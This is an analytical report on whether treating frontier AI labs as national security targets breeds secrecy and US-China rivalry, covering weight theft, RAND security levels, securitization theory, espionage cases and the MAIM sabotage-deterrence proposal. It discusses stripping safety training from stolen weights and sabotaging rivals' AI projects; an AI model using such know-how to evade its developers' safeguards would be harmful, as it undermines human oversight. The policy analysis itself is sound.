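# Does treating AI labs as national security targets fuel secrecy and arms races?

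## What it means to treat an AI lab as a national security target

A frontier lab is a company that trains the most capable general AI models. The best known are OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Since about 2024, governments, security researchers and the companies themselves have pressed for, and partly adopted, protections borrowed from weapons programmes, including sealed facilities, background investigations of staff, classified tests and legal limits on what foreigners may see. Critics say this treatment intensifies the rivalry between the United States and China, hides dangerous work from people who ought to check it, and makes agreement between states harder. Defenders answer that a poorly guarded lab makes theft, sabotage and conflict more likely. A third group wants strong security without the rivalry or the general secrecy.

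### What there is to steal

The main prize is a model's weights, the numbers it learns in training. A thief who copies them can run the model, but would also need its architecture, a much smaller secret that he might be able to infer from the weights. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), a study by the American research organisation RAND, explains that weights are so attractive because they condense the computing power, data and engineering that went into training. Training GPT-4 reportedly cost $78 million and Google's Gemini Ultra nearly $200 million, yet RAND put the cost of running such a model at under half a cent per thousand tokens (word fragments).

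Stolen AI is more immediately useful than stolen chip designs, because a thief still has to build hardware from the designs. "AI's different, it's code," the former White House cyber official Andrew Grotto said in Axios' *Insider threats are AI developers next hurdle* (2024). A thief can also strip out the developer's safety training, as Lisa Thiergart pointed out in *Security* (2025). Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a non-profit that designs security for AI labs to withstand attacks by states.

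Theft of a model's weights is worse than improper use of the model, because the developer can't shut off a stolen copy. In April 2026 Anthropic learned that a few contractors at data-labelling firms had exploited a flaw to obtain a key to its models, including Mythos Preview, one of its most capable. The access had been open for weeks, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*, but nobody took weights, and Anthropic contained the problem within 90 minutes of learning of it.

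A lab's know-how is also a target. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in his 2024 essay series Situational Awareness that the labs' algorithmic secrets, the methods that make training work better, could be worth as much to China as a tenfold or greater increase in computing power. These secrets are also harder to guard than model weights, which run to terabytes and can be kept in one place. A follow-up RAND study observed that insights are spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads. A state might also prefer to sabotage a rival's model rather than copy it. Thiergart expects the incentive for sabotage to rise steeply once AI systems do much of the research that produces their successors, because even a short setback could then be decisive.

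### Two meanings of "target"

An AI lab can be a target of espionage. In March 2024 the US Justice Department indicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, for stealing AI secrets and sharing them with two Chinese companies. He was convicted in January 2026. In October 2026 prosecutors charged Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi citizen and OpenAI engineer, with planting a recording device in a company conference room. The FBI's director called the protection of AI secrets "one of our highest counterintelligence priorities", according to Mint's *AI companies play cat-and-mouse with secret-stealing spies*. The Alfozan case is weaker evidence of state espionage than that remark implies because, as his lawyer noted, he is charged under a recording statute and is not accused of stealing trade secrets or working for a foreign government.

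A lab can also be a target of its own government, which wants to protect it and, increasingly, to have a say in what it does. Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, urged Washington to treat the labs as strategic national assets. That can mean guards and money, but also government authority over the product. Early in 2026 the Pentagon clashed with Anthropic, which supplied its Claude models for government and classified use but ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. Later that year the government directed a temporary restriction on access to Fable 5, an Anthropic model the company had judged ready for release. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* treats such episodes as points on a continuum that runs from reporting duties, through government permission for some deployments, to seizure of the company.

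The two meanings are easy to confuse because people usually argue for more state involvement by citing a case of spying. But a government could protect a lab from theft without interfering in its decisions, or take control of its releases while doing little to improve its security.

### The ladder of measures

"National security treatment" covers a range of things, and people who argue about it often have different rungs in mind. From the most ordinary to the most state-like:

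1. Ordinary corporate security. OpenAI tells its staff not to wear the company's logo outside the office and to wipe whiteboards after meetings, in case someone has compromised the cleaners.
2. Hardening against states, meaning technical, physical and personnel measures that would trouble an intelligence agency. Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*, propose to keep weights in enclaves with no connection to outside networks and a physical cap on how fast data can leave. For illustration, one terabyte takes about three months to pass through a line capped at one megabit per second.
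3. Counterintelligence vetting, to catch spies and recruited insiders. The same draft standard sorts employees into five tiers; those at the top undergo interviews, as do their references, and may enter the most sensitive areas only in pairs.
4. Export controls, which limit what a company may pass to foreigners, including foreign nationals inside the country. Washington's limits on sales of Nvidia chips to China are the familiar example, and in June 2026 it issued an export control directive that bore on the AI industry's own work.
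5. Classified testing. An executive order of June 2026 created a voluntary 30-day route by which labs can give the government access to models before release, for tests whose contents are classified.
6. Security clearances, by which a government decides after an investigation that a person may be given classified information. Aschenbrenner wants them for the research staff of any lab close to human-level AI, who would work in rooms built for handling secrets.
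7. Defence contracts, such as the work that led to Anthropic's quarrel with the Pentagon.

A lab need not climb the rungs in this order. Anthropic's models were in classified settings well before anyone had built the enclaves on the second rung. A company can attempt the first three rungs alone, although Thiergart and colleagues say their own vetting scheme only approximates government clearance and leave open whether it is enough. *AI Security Priorities*, a research agenda from July 2026, says that only a government can supply the secure sites and counterintelligence support that the strongest protection needs. It also says that no firm has a commercial reason to pay for this protection, because each added layer costs more while most of the benefit goes to society.

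### RAND's five security levels

Much of this debate uses the security levels (SLs) from RAND's 2024 study, each defined by the attacker it should stop. The study drew on interviews with about thirty experts from labs, government and the security industry. It catalogued 38 ways of stealing model weights, from guessed passwords to armed break-ins, and estimated how feasible each would be for five classes of attacker. For example, RAND (2024) estimated in its press release that an amateur has less than a 20 percent chance of finding and exploiting an existing flaw in a lab's machine learning software, while the most capable state has more than an 80 percent chance.

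| Level | Attacker it should stop | Typical measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights kept only on servers, outside security reviews |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Insider threat programme, interfaces that resist copying |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking groups | Limits on data output built into hardware, tighter physical guarding |
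| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Complete network isolation, protection equal to that for top secret material |

RAND offered these levels as guidelines, and the higher ones are less certain. Its experts largely agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed deeply about the top levels. Some thought SL3 measures would hold off any attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top state that had made the attack a priority. In 2024, RAND judged that SL5 was impossible to achieve at the time and would probably require help from the national security agencies.

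The labs do not publish ratings on RAND's scale, so their current security levels have to be inferred from indirect evidence. In May 2025, Thiergart estimated that most were finishing SL2 and moving into SL3, with a few further ahead and some well behind. That month Anthropic activated its "AI Safety Level 3" protections, which are meant partly to prevent the theft of model weights (Anthropic, *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections*, 2025). Despite the similar name, this level is on Anthropic's own scale, not RAND's.

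Google DeepMind ties its security to what a model can do. Its *Frontier Safety Framework* (April 2026) recommends a security level called "2+" for models that could give serious help to, say, a weapons maker. The newsletter post *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* describes this level as RAND's SL2 with extra measures against insiders and well-funded non-state groups. But the framework also lets the company accept a lower level as adequate, for instance if it matches what others apply to similar models, so one lab's standard can depend on its competitors'.

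According to NDTV's *OpenAI Employees Warned About Operational Security Lapses For Years*, former OpenAI employees say they warned for years that anyone with access to the code could see the technical details of many projects. In August 2026, an executive moved a quarter of the company's production engineers to security work. OpenAI says it invests heavily in defending against insiders, criminals and states, and that its recent actions show its security programme is working.

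None of this looks like SL5, the security level that the SL5 Task Force aims to make available to labs by 2028 or 2029. The task force also wants a lab to be able to activate SL5 within six months of deciding to. It is planning for an attacker with the equivalent of a thousand people, years of time and up to a billion dollars.

### Security, secrecy and securitization

This report distinguishes between security, secrecy and securitization. Security means protection against theft and sabotage. Secrecy means withholding information from thieves and also from people with a legitimate interest in it, such as the public, other scientists, regulators or allies. Securitization, a term from international relations theory, means persuading an audience that an issue is a threat to survival, so that exceptional measures become legitimate.

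A lab could keep its weights in a sealed vault that nobody can copy from, while letting independent inspectors test the model inside and publish any dangers they find. It would have high security and low secrecy, and it could justify that security without appealing to national survival. Parts of this already exist. The draft SL5 standard describes such a vault and was posted online for criticism. Anthropic guards its weights, but its *Risk Report* (2026) publicly explains why the company thinks its models are unlikely to sabotage its work. This is a self-assessment, which falls well short of an outside audit.

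A lab can also withhold its research without securing it. Aschenbrenner wrote in 2024 that the leading labs had stopped publishing their advances, but that people chatted about them at San Francisco parties. Other scientists therefore lost access to work that a competent spy could still obtain.

Securing a lab always involves some secrecy. RAND's SL4 includes keeping sensitive details of the security system confidential, and any lab has facts about its defences that it cannot responsibly share. RAND also noted that when a lab leaves everything to internal teams, outsiders cannot judge whether the protection is real.

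### The critics' chain and the opposing claim

Few people in this debate oppose securing AI labs. The Cairo Review essay, which sharply criticizes the way Anthropic talks about China, accepts that democracies need a serious strategy for securing model weights. Critics worry that protection brings an adversarial framing, that this framing widens secrecy, that secrecy lowers trust and scrutiny, and that lower trust speeds the race and blocks agreement. These are four separate causal claims, and someone can accept one and doubt the next.

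The national security framing arises because it is hard to argue for security that can withstand a state without naming the state. An article in The Cairo Review charges that Anthropic merges the case for safety with the case for keeping a decisive lead over China, and that Beijing will therefore read "every U.S. lab-government tie as evidence of containment".

The critics also argue that once officials and companies see a lab as part of national defence, the habits of defence work spread beyond the assets being protected, and tests become classified. When the US government restricted Fable 5, it cited a way round the model's safeguards but gave no evidence or specifics. A Commerce Department page announcing that more companies had joined voluntary government evaluations disappeared shortly after it went up.

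People outside the labs then have less information, which weakens the domestic scrutiny that might catch a dangerous system and leaves foreign rivals guessing. *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025) covers the contest to build AI that matches people across most tasks. In it, Sarah Kreps argues that a long period of uncertainty about what the other side has is the main source of miscalculation, and Karl Mueller argues that leaders act on what they believe about a rival's AI, whether or not it is true.

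In the last step, suspicion gives a government reason to hurry, because it cannot tell how far ahead its rival is. Miles Brundage, in the same collection, warns that fierce rivalry already leads developers to cut corners on safety. A suspicious government also has reason to doubt any treaty. Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe point out that civilian and military AI are often functionally identical, so checking compliance would require intrusive access to military and economic secrets. The whole chain rests on what scholars call the security dilemma, in which steps one state takes to protect itself make another feel less safe.

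The opposing view is that the danger comes from weak security. Aschenbrenner argues that if China stole the weights of a system able to automate AI research, the United States would immediately lose its lead and both countries would have to race with no margin for safety. A lead of a year or two would have left time to be careful. Weak security would also let terrorists and smaller states obtain the same models with every safeguard removed. It encourages sabotage too, since rivals are more tempted to attack when they expect to succeed, and Mueller lists hardening facilities among the ways to deter an attack. On this view, protection makes restraint feasible, and the government has to get involved soon because private firms cannot hold off a determined intelligence service alone and secure data centres take years to build.

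## The case that securitization entrenches rivalry

If a lab can't hold off a foreign intelligence service alone, someone has to persuade the government to help, usually by presenting AI as a contest for national survival. Critics think this framing commits governments to a race and makes safety rules look like a handicap.

### How an issue becomes a security issue

The theory comes from the Copenhagen School, a group of international relations scholars around Ole Wæver and Barry Buzan. Wæver set it out in "Securitization and Desecuritization" (1995), and he, Buzan and Jaap de Wilde developed it in *Security: A New Framework for Analysis* (1998). A securitizing actor, someone with the standing to be believed, declares that something threatens the existence of a referent object, the thing that needs protecting. The actor then asks an audience to accept exceptional measures that ordinary politics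 would rule out. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells (2025), in *The Securitization of Artificial Intelligence*, stress that the audience's agreement proves only that the claim was persuasive. The threat may be real, exaggerated or imaginary.

In *Against Aschenbrenner*, Gideon Futerman (writing online as Deogin, 2024) gives an example in which the size of a harm does little to determine whether a military response is considered. Suppose a country builds a coal plant near its border, and the pollution kills ten of its neighbour's citizens every year. Nobody expects the neighbour to bomb the plant. If the country instead fired a missile that killed five, bombing the launch site would be a serious option.

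Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, made a securitizing claim about AI in the Washington Post in 2024. He warned that if China took the lead, it would force companies to hand over user data, find new ways to spy on its own citizens and build new cyberweapons. *The AI Arms Race Isn't Inevitable* (Werner, 2024) analyzes the article using the Copenhagen School's framework. Altman is the actor, and his authority comes from running OpenAI. The referent object is the United States, along with Western values; Werner notes that Altman's "we" covers both himself and the country. The existential threat is a China with better AI. The audience is the American security and regulatory establishment, although Chinese leaders can also read the article. The measures Altman wants are huge joint investments by government and companies in AI infrastructure.

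That last element fits the theory badly, because subsidised data centres are ordinary industrial policy. The same year, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, an advisory body, recommended to Congress a programme modelled on the Manhattan Project to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), or human-level AI. This proposal came closer to what the Copenhagen scholars had in mind.

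Desecuritization means moving an issue back into ordinary politics, where people weigh it against other things they want. Wæver generally preferred it, partly because he feared states would use security claims to expand their power.

Applied to AI labs, the critics' argument depends on four premises: that the facts don't require presenting AI as a matter of national survival, that choosing to present it that way affects what governments do, that the effect is harmful, and that the resulting rivalry is hard to call off.

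### National survival as a choice

People can present AI as a threat to one nation or to all of humanity, a distinction the political scientist Nathan Sears drew in a 2023 doctoral thesis at the University of Toronto. When speakers securitize an issue for a nation, the threat is usually a rival and the remedy is military strength or deterrence. When they securitize it for humanity, which scholars call macrosecuritization, the threat is the technology and the remedies are mutual restraint and limits on sovereignty. The Center for AI Safety's one-sentence statement of 2023, which ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war, is an example of macrosecuritization.

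Futerman uses Sears's distinction to criticise Leopold Aschenbrenner's Situational Awareness. He counts 31 mentions of "national security" in the essays and six of "humanity". Of seven uses of "existential", three describe a race with China and only one clearly refers to the danger AI poses to humanity. Word counts are a crude guide to a writer's priorities, and Stephen Clare, replying online to Futerman's essay, pointed out that Aschenbrenner wants an American lead as a means of safeguarding everyone's future. Futerman answers that the motive makes little practical difference, because a national programme to beat China would have the same effects whether its founders were nationalists or universalists.

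One objection is that the espionage is real. Linwei Ding took Google's secrets, and he would have done so even if nobody had written about an AI race. Critics of securitization can accept this. Ding's case went through the ordinary criminal courts, and Futerman thinks normal politics could also produce better cybersecurity and limits on the spread of model weights. His answer is convincing for common theft but less so for threats at the top of RAND's scale, where it is hard to see how a company would get the government help it needs without somebody invoking national security.

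Rita Floyd's *The Morality of Security* (2019) adapts just war theory to argue that securitization can be justified if the threat is real, the referent object is worth protecting, the actor is sincere, the expected good outweighs the harm, and there is no better alternative. A programme to protect dangerous model weights from theft could plausibly meet these conditions, but a national race for lasting dominance would struggle to meet the last two. If Floyd is right, critics must show that securitizing AI causes more harm than it prevents, not just that it has happened.

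Some critics even doubt the value of strong security at AI labs. In a reply to a reader, Futerman suggested that poor cybersecurity might make a pause more likely, since a country gains less by racing if its rival can steal the result. Werner thinks governments might move towards cooperation if nobody can secure model weights, although she also calls securing them the most critical factor in keeping America's lead. Neither gives an example of a government that slowed a weapons programme for this reason.

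### What the language licenses

Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells studied how Americans talk about AI and security in 25 "speech acts", meaning texts and statements from government bodies, technical and scientific organisations, CNN and The New York Times. They sorted passages under thirty codes, such as "adversary" and "regulation", then counted how often each code appeared and noted which ones appeared together.

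They found two grammars, one threat-based and one risk-based. In the threat-based grammar, speakers name an enemy and demand urgent action, which licenses exceptional measures such as secrecy and freedom from the usual constraints. In the risk-based grammar, speakers describe conditions that could lead to harm, often without naming an enemy, which licenses precautions such as monitoring, safety margins and regulation. Two of the 25 speech acts used neither grammar and treated AI as ordinary politics.

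Their clearest contrast is between a 2019 report by the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, which advised the president and Congress, and President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI. The commission referred to China 696 times.

| Share of all coded passages | Commission report (2019) | Executive order (2023) |
|---|---|---|
| "Militarization" | 10.67% | 1.60% |
| "Regulation" | 3.34% | 20.32% |

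The researchers chose only twenty-five items, selected for their authority and subject, so these percentages cannot represent American policy as a whole. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells also found the evidence inconclusive on whether threat language went with Trump's first term and risk language with Biden's. A bigger problem for the critics is that the study analyses language but does not trace any measure back to the language that supposedly justified it. A national security commission will naturally write about defence, and the researchers themselves think that an institution's mandate shapes its language. The threat language may therefore result from decisions that governments had already made when they set up the commission.

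Securitization scholars have argued for decades about whether a security claim gets its effect from the speech itself or from its setting. Vuori (2025), in *Securitization as a context-changing speech act*, describes two camps. The "philosophical" camp, which he joins, studies what a speaker does in making a security claim. The claim can change people's rights and duties, much as a promise creates an obligation. The "sociological" camp asks whether the claim sways its audience, and gives more weight to the speaker's power, the listeners' outlook and the politics of the moment.

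The sociological view weakens the critics' advice. If Altman's article had any effect, it may be because Washington already distrusted China, in which case a gentler article would have changed little. Vuori himself holds speakers responsible for what they say, but he considers securitization neither necessary nor sufficient for a security policy. The critics can fairly accuse Altman and Aschenbrenner of making exceptional measures more respectable, but they can't show that governments would have avoided them if the two men had kept quiet.

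### Race language and safety rules

The critics have better evidence that officials and companies use the race with China to argue against regulation. In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri (2025), a legal scholar at Peking University, calls this the "Regulation Sacrifice", in which governments drop oversight to win the race and plan to fix any problems later. He quotes Senator Ted Cruz, who said in 2025 that the way to beat China was to "outrace them in innovation" and not to burden developers with European-style rules. When President Trump rescinded Biden's executive order on AI that January, the White House called its requirements onerous and a threat to American technological leadership. OpenAI told the administration that state AI laws could undermine national security, and Google asked for federal law to override state rules on frontier models, also partly on security grounds.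 Abiri thinks the Chinese government is making a narrower version of the same trade-off.

He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a burst of speed produces a lasting lead, regulation slows developers enough to matter, and getting there first adds more security than a lightly governed rush takes away.

Abiri disputes the first assumption using results from Chatbot Arena, where users compare models' answers and vote. The best American model's advantage over the best Chinese one shrank from 9.3 percent in January 2024 to 1.7 percent in February 2025, even though the United States had about ten times as much AI computing power. These figures are now old, and users' votes are a poor measure of who will first automate AI research, which is the lead Aschenbrenner cares about. Abiri's account of how advantages disappear also includes the leak of Meta's LLaMA model and a 2023 breach at OpenAI,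 which defenders of hardening would cite as evidence that the labs need better security.

He has less direct evidence against the second assumption. He argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can speed up development, but much of the research he draws on concerns environmental regulation. On the third, he expects cyberattacks and mass disinformation to come first, then help with biological weapons, then systems that nobody can control. Oversight is meant to catch all of these dangers, so a country that abandons it to get ahead of a rival may expose itself to them sooner.

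Race talk can also lower the standards a military uses to decide whether a system is safe. Khlaaf and Myers West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, compare AI with nuclear power. Chauncey Starr, an engineer who had worked on the Manhattan Project, proposed limiting the risk from nuclear power to about 100 deaths a year per million people, roughly the risk people accept in daily life. He thought technical experts should measure the risk and democratic institutions should decide how much was acceptable. AI companies, by contrast, set their own goals, such as avoiding "large-scale catastrophe", without attaching numbers to them. Khlaaf and Myers West argue that the supposed race with China is then used to justify military use of these systems. Corporate secrecy about the model and military classification of its use together make independent scrutiny even harder.

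Americans developed those strict nuclear standards during an arms race with the Soviet Union, which also counts against the critics' premise. Rivalry evidently doesn't have to lower safety standards. The critics disagree on a remedy, too. Khlaaf and Myers West regard existential risk from AI as speculative and blame talk of it, and of a race, for displacing proper safety engineering, while Futerman wants governments to take that risk seriously as a threat to all of humanity.

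The AI Now Institute, where Khlaaf and Myers West work, says the leading AI companies benefit from the arms race framing. It reports that opponents of a federal data protection law, of antitrust reforms in 2022 and of an AI accountability bill all used the arms race as a key argument. Companies also gain state patronage and a claim to be too strategically important to fail. OpenAI has argued that its freedom to train on copyrighted material is a matter of national security. But the same rivalry has led to chip export restrictions that have closed off a large market to Nvidia and Oracle, which strongly object. Those who profit from the arms race argument may also believe it, and Werner thinks the early writings of Altman and Anthropic's Dario Amodei show a sincere belief that AI is a winner-take-all game.

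The race argument sometimes fails. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a ten-year ban on state regulation of AI. The ban's supporters warned that the United States would otherwise lose to China, but it did not become law.

Security language can also win support for safety rules. Biden's order cited dangers in biotechnology, cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, and it required developers of the largest models to report on their training and test results. It based that requirement on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law written for wartime mobilisation. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells observe that such reporting is routine for drugs and aircraft, so in principle governments could require it without securitizing AI. But ordinary politics had not produced a federal reporting duty for AI by 2023. Trump then revoked the order in the name of American leadership, which supports the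 critics' worry that safety rules may not last long once officials judge them by their effect on a race.

Some measures that a government takes purely for its own protection help everyone. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells give the example of a state that fears AI-designed pathogens and so makes developers limit what their models can do in biology. Rules forcing American labs to protect their model weights from China would also keep those weights from terrorists. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells conclude that the consequences depend less on whose security a government invokes than on which threat it has in mind and how it responds. This is a significant concession from scholars who prefer risk language, because it means that much of the criticism of racing need not apply to making a lab more secure.

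### Whether governments can call off a race

The critics rely mainly on Sears for the claim that national rivalry crowds out cooperation. Futerman reports that Sears examined ten issues, from atomic energy to biodiversity loss, on which people had urged states to act for humanity's survival. Sears found that these efforts failed when the great powers could not agree that the common danger came first. In the major failures, including the Baruch Plan for international control of atomic energy, concern for national security prevailed. Efforts on the ozone hole, nuclear winter, nuclear proliferation and biological weapons at least partly succeeded.

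Ten cases cannot easily separate cause from effect. Fierce rivalry could produce both the nationalist language and the failure to agree, and protecting the ozone layer never required a state to give up a military advantage. Biological weapons are a closer comparison to AI. Ulloa Ruiz and Bas Graells note that states initially dismantled their programmes for national security reasons, which for the United States meant keeping the weapons from spreading to adversaries, and only later negotiated the Biological Weapons Convention. The Soviet Union joined the treaty but kept making the weapons in secret.

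Futerman's best argument is powerful because it applies even if the United States gains the lead that Aschenbrenner hopes to use for safety. To build that lead, officials would first have to convince the country that falling behind would be fatal. At the critical moment they would have to set that belief aside and slow down. Futerman doubts that they could, since security establishments are prone to see races that aren't there. The Manhattan Project continued after Germany's bomb effort had failed, and in the "missile gap" of the late 1950s Americans believed that they trailed the Soviet Union when they were ahead.

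Werner also argues that there is a feedback loop in which American talk of a winner-take-all contest pushes China to speed up, and China's progress then vindicates the talk. Her examples are China's limits on exports of gallium and germanium, which chipmakers need, and a $47.5 billion semiconductor fund it announced in May 2024. But both followed American restrictions on chips, so they are better evidence that China responds to hostile measures than that it responds to hostile language.

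Clare mainly objects that Futerman treats the matter as a choice between narratives when the real problem is incentives. If superintelligence would confer a decisive advantage, any state could gain by breaking a treaty and would fear that others were about to. Futerman replies that this depends on what states want. If they mainly want to be safe, and see that a rival's breakthrough could undo nuclear deterrence, both sides may prefer that nobody builds superintelligence. He admits his argument won't persuade someone who thinks cooperation is very difficult, making AI safe is fairly easy and an American lead would be best for the world. Clare also asked him to show that securitization is more dangerous than the alternative, since a failed attempt at cooperation also carries risks, such as the spread of dangerous models and lasting authoritarian rule. Futerman's essay does not make that comparison.

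Rivalry might also leave room for limited cooperation. *High vs. Low AGI* (Max, 2025) cites Tom Casier's 2020 study of the European Union and Russia, which found that trade and energy links survived a deep political crisis. Max suggests that technical work on AI safety could also continue while states compete. The precedent offers little comfort, because that trade was cut deeply after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in 2022. Even while the links lasted, they did little to soften either side's view of the other. American and Chinese engineers might similarly agree on how to test a model while their governments kept racing to build the next one.

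## The case that weak security invites conflict

Defenders of strong security also fear a race between the United States and China, but they think weak security at the labs is more likely to start one than strong security. They have to show that a rival could steal from or sabotage the labs fairly easily, and that this vulnerability makes conflict more likely.

### The margin for caution

Aschenbrenner set out the argument in "Lock Down the Labs", a chapter of Situational Awareness. He thinks that with a lead of one or two years, the United States could spend an extra six months making sure that a superintelligent system was safe, or use the system to develop defences against new weapons, but that it could do neither with a lead of one or two months. He most fears the theft of a model that can automate AI research, which could wipe out even a long lead.

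He concedes that stealing GPT-4 would have done little for China, but he sees security as urgent because secure data centres take years to build. A lab that reached human-level AI without them would have to keep going while China copied its work, or pause until its security caught up and risk losing the lead. As a precedent, he cites the physicists who kept a key measurement from Germany in 1940.

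The argument assumes that a short lead in superintelligence could be militarily decisive. James Fearon, a political scientist at Stanford, disputes this in the collection by Kreps and colleagues. He doubts that any AI could reliably destroy a well-hidden nuclear arsenal in one strike or stop every warhead. North Korea has a tiny economy, yet its nuclear weapons protect it from invasion by far stronger enemies. If Fearon is right, a nuclear power could survive losing the AI race and has less reason to take extreme measures, but this would only calm a government that believed it.

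In June 2024, Aschenbrenner predicted that American labs would leak the key breakthroughs to China within 12 to 24 months. That period is over and no such leak has become public, although a successful theft would probably stay secret. He also expected American labs to pull far ahead unless someone stole their methods, but by early 2025 Chinese chatbots had nearly caught up in users' ratings. The narrow gap could be due to theft or to the skill of Chinese researchers, so it does not show whether American methods were stolen.

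### What is on the public record

There appears to be no publicly confirmed case of a state stealing the weights of a leading lab's flagship model. Aschenbrenner quotes the investor Marc Andreessen, who wrote that he assumed China was getting nightly downloads of all American AI research. Arnold cites a 2025 report in which the consultancy Gladstone AI said Chinese intelligence probably already had access to important secrets, including model weights, but he does not identify any stolen model.

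The best documented theft is Linwei Ding's. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, he uploaded more than two thousand pages of Google's trade secrets to a personal account between May 2022 and April 2023. During that time he was negotiating a job with one Chinese company and founding another. The files described Google's AI chips, its networking hardware and the software that joins thousands of chips into a supercomputer. The department does not mention model weights. According to the indictment, Ding pasted the material into Apple Notes, turned the notes into PDFs and uploaded those.

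In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding on seven counts of trade secret theft and seven of economic espionage. In August Judge Vince Chhabria threw out the espionage counts because prosecutors had not shown that Ding intended to benefit the Chinese government or knew that he would, according to Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026). The judge's order, quoted in Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, concerned Ding's state of mind while he was uploading the files. Ding did promise to help China catch up in computing power when he applied to a government talent programme in Shanghai, but not until late 2023.

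Judge Chhabria sentenced Ding in September to one day less than a year in prison. NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?* reports that the standard range was zero to six months, which the judge thought too low for such a brazen theft. The Justice Department is appealing the dismissal of the espionage charges, according to Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026), and Ding is appealing his conviction, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding's company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. So far, the case has proved that an insider could steal from Google for about a year, but not that he did it for Beijing.

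The New York Times reported in July 2024 that a hacker had entered OpenAI's internal messaging system early in 2023 and copied details of its technology from a staff discussion forum. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI builds and stores its models. Executives told employees and the board, but not the public or the FBI, because they believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government. The breach is evidence of weak security, not of state espionage. But outsiders learned of it more than a year late, so other thefts may well be missing from the public record.

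The most extensive accusations concern distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on the answers of a stronger one, without access to the stronger model's weights. Three American security agencies, the NSA, CISA and the FBI, made the accusation formally in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026). They alleged that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had extracted billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, partly by using proxies to get around geographic restrictions. The agencies thought the Chinese government was probably aware of this, which is a weaker claim than saying it ordered the extraction.

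China's commerce ministry called the allegations groundless. *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), in the state-run Global Times, reported that the ministry described distillation as a neutral technique that American developers also use, accused Washington of a double standard and threatened countermeasures if the United States acted against Chinese companies. Chinese officials may have been a little more flexible in private. A US official told Reuters that at meetings in July the Chinese officials had said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but had made no concrete commitments (*China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*).

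Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents, and found that distillation of American models had spread from research into industry and that Beijing was encouraging distillation to make AI cheaper. Distillation is not in itself illegal, and it cannot reproduce everything a leading model can do. Accusations against particular companies are harder to check than the general practice. OpenAI traced the core of one campaign to people linked to Moonshot, which has denied developing its models through distillation. International Business Times UK's *DeepSeek and Moonshot AI Accused of Copying GPT-6 Astra Capabilities* (2026) notes that the latest allegations, about OpenAI's flagship model, rest largely on anonymous sources and statements by American AI providers. They mainly concern breaches of service agreements, and no court has ruled on them.

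### Cheap attacks are tempting

A state can deter an attack by making it likely to fail or by threatening to retaliate. Karl Mueller, writing in the collection by Kreps and colleagues, explains that the threat of retaliation is a poor deterrent to small attacks on AI projects, because the victim may not know who corrupted a training run and nobody would expect a nuclear response to it. A lab's own defences therefore matter most against this kind of attack. Mueller adds that defences need to make an attack expensive as well as unlikely to succeed, because an attacker who risks almost nothing may try even with a tiny chance of success. Arnold reports that Gladstone found attacks costing less than $20,000 that could paralyse a data centre.

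Weak security can cause conflict only if a rival wants to attack, the weak defences affect its decision, and the victim notices and responds. The distillation dispute partly supports the second condition. Anthropic says that new safeguards cut the data harvested from its models by roughly 90 to 99 percent. Anonymous sources then told The Information, a technology publication, that the Chinese labs had turned to OpenAI because its defences were looser. If so, attackers do look for weaker defences, but Anthropic's improvements partly moved the problem to a competitor. Securing the model weights would not have helped either company, since the distillers used the same interface as paying customers.

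The evidence on sabotage is thinner. States have attacked rivals' nuclear programmes, as with Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian enrichment equipment, but no comparable attack on a frontier lab has come to light. Mueller also points out that China might be content to follow closely behind and make better use of what the Americans invent. In that case it would have good reason to spy on American labs but little reason to sabotage them. Weak security would then invite theft but might make sabotage less likely, which weakens arguments that treat the two as a single danger.

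In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, founder of the data company Scale AI, argue that the ease of sabotage can keep the peace. They expect states to disable any rival project that threatens to dominate them or to escape control, and they think this prospect will deter such projects. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the nuclear age. Their example of an escalation ladder starts with spying and climbs through covert sabotage, open cyberattacks and strikes on data centres to wider hostilities. They put the theft of model weights on the same rung as covert sabotage.

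They would therefore like states to agree not to fortify their largest data centres, much as the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to limit missile defences in 1972. They think trying to keep out a superpower would fail, damage the country that tried it and increase the risk of escalation. So although people often cite their paper to support locking down the labs, it supports only part of that programme.

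MAIM works only if each side can see what the other is building, tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one, and trust that a limited attack will stay limited. Nobody knows whether these conditions would hold. Mueller argues that they might not, because a state that was losing the race might willingly accept damage to its own AI sector in exchange for greater damage to the leader's. The threat of a matching response would not deter such a state.

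### Planning for the worst

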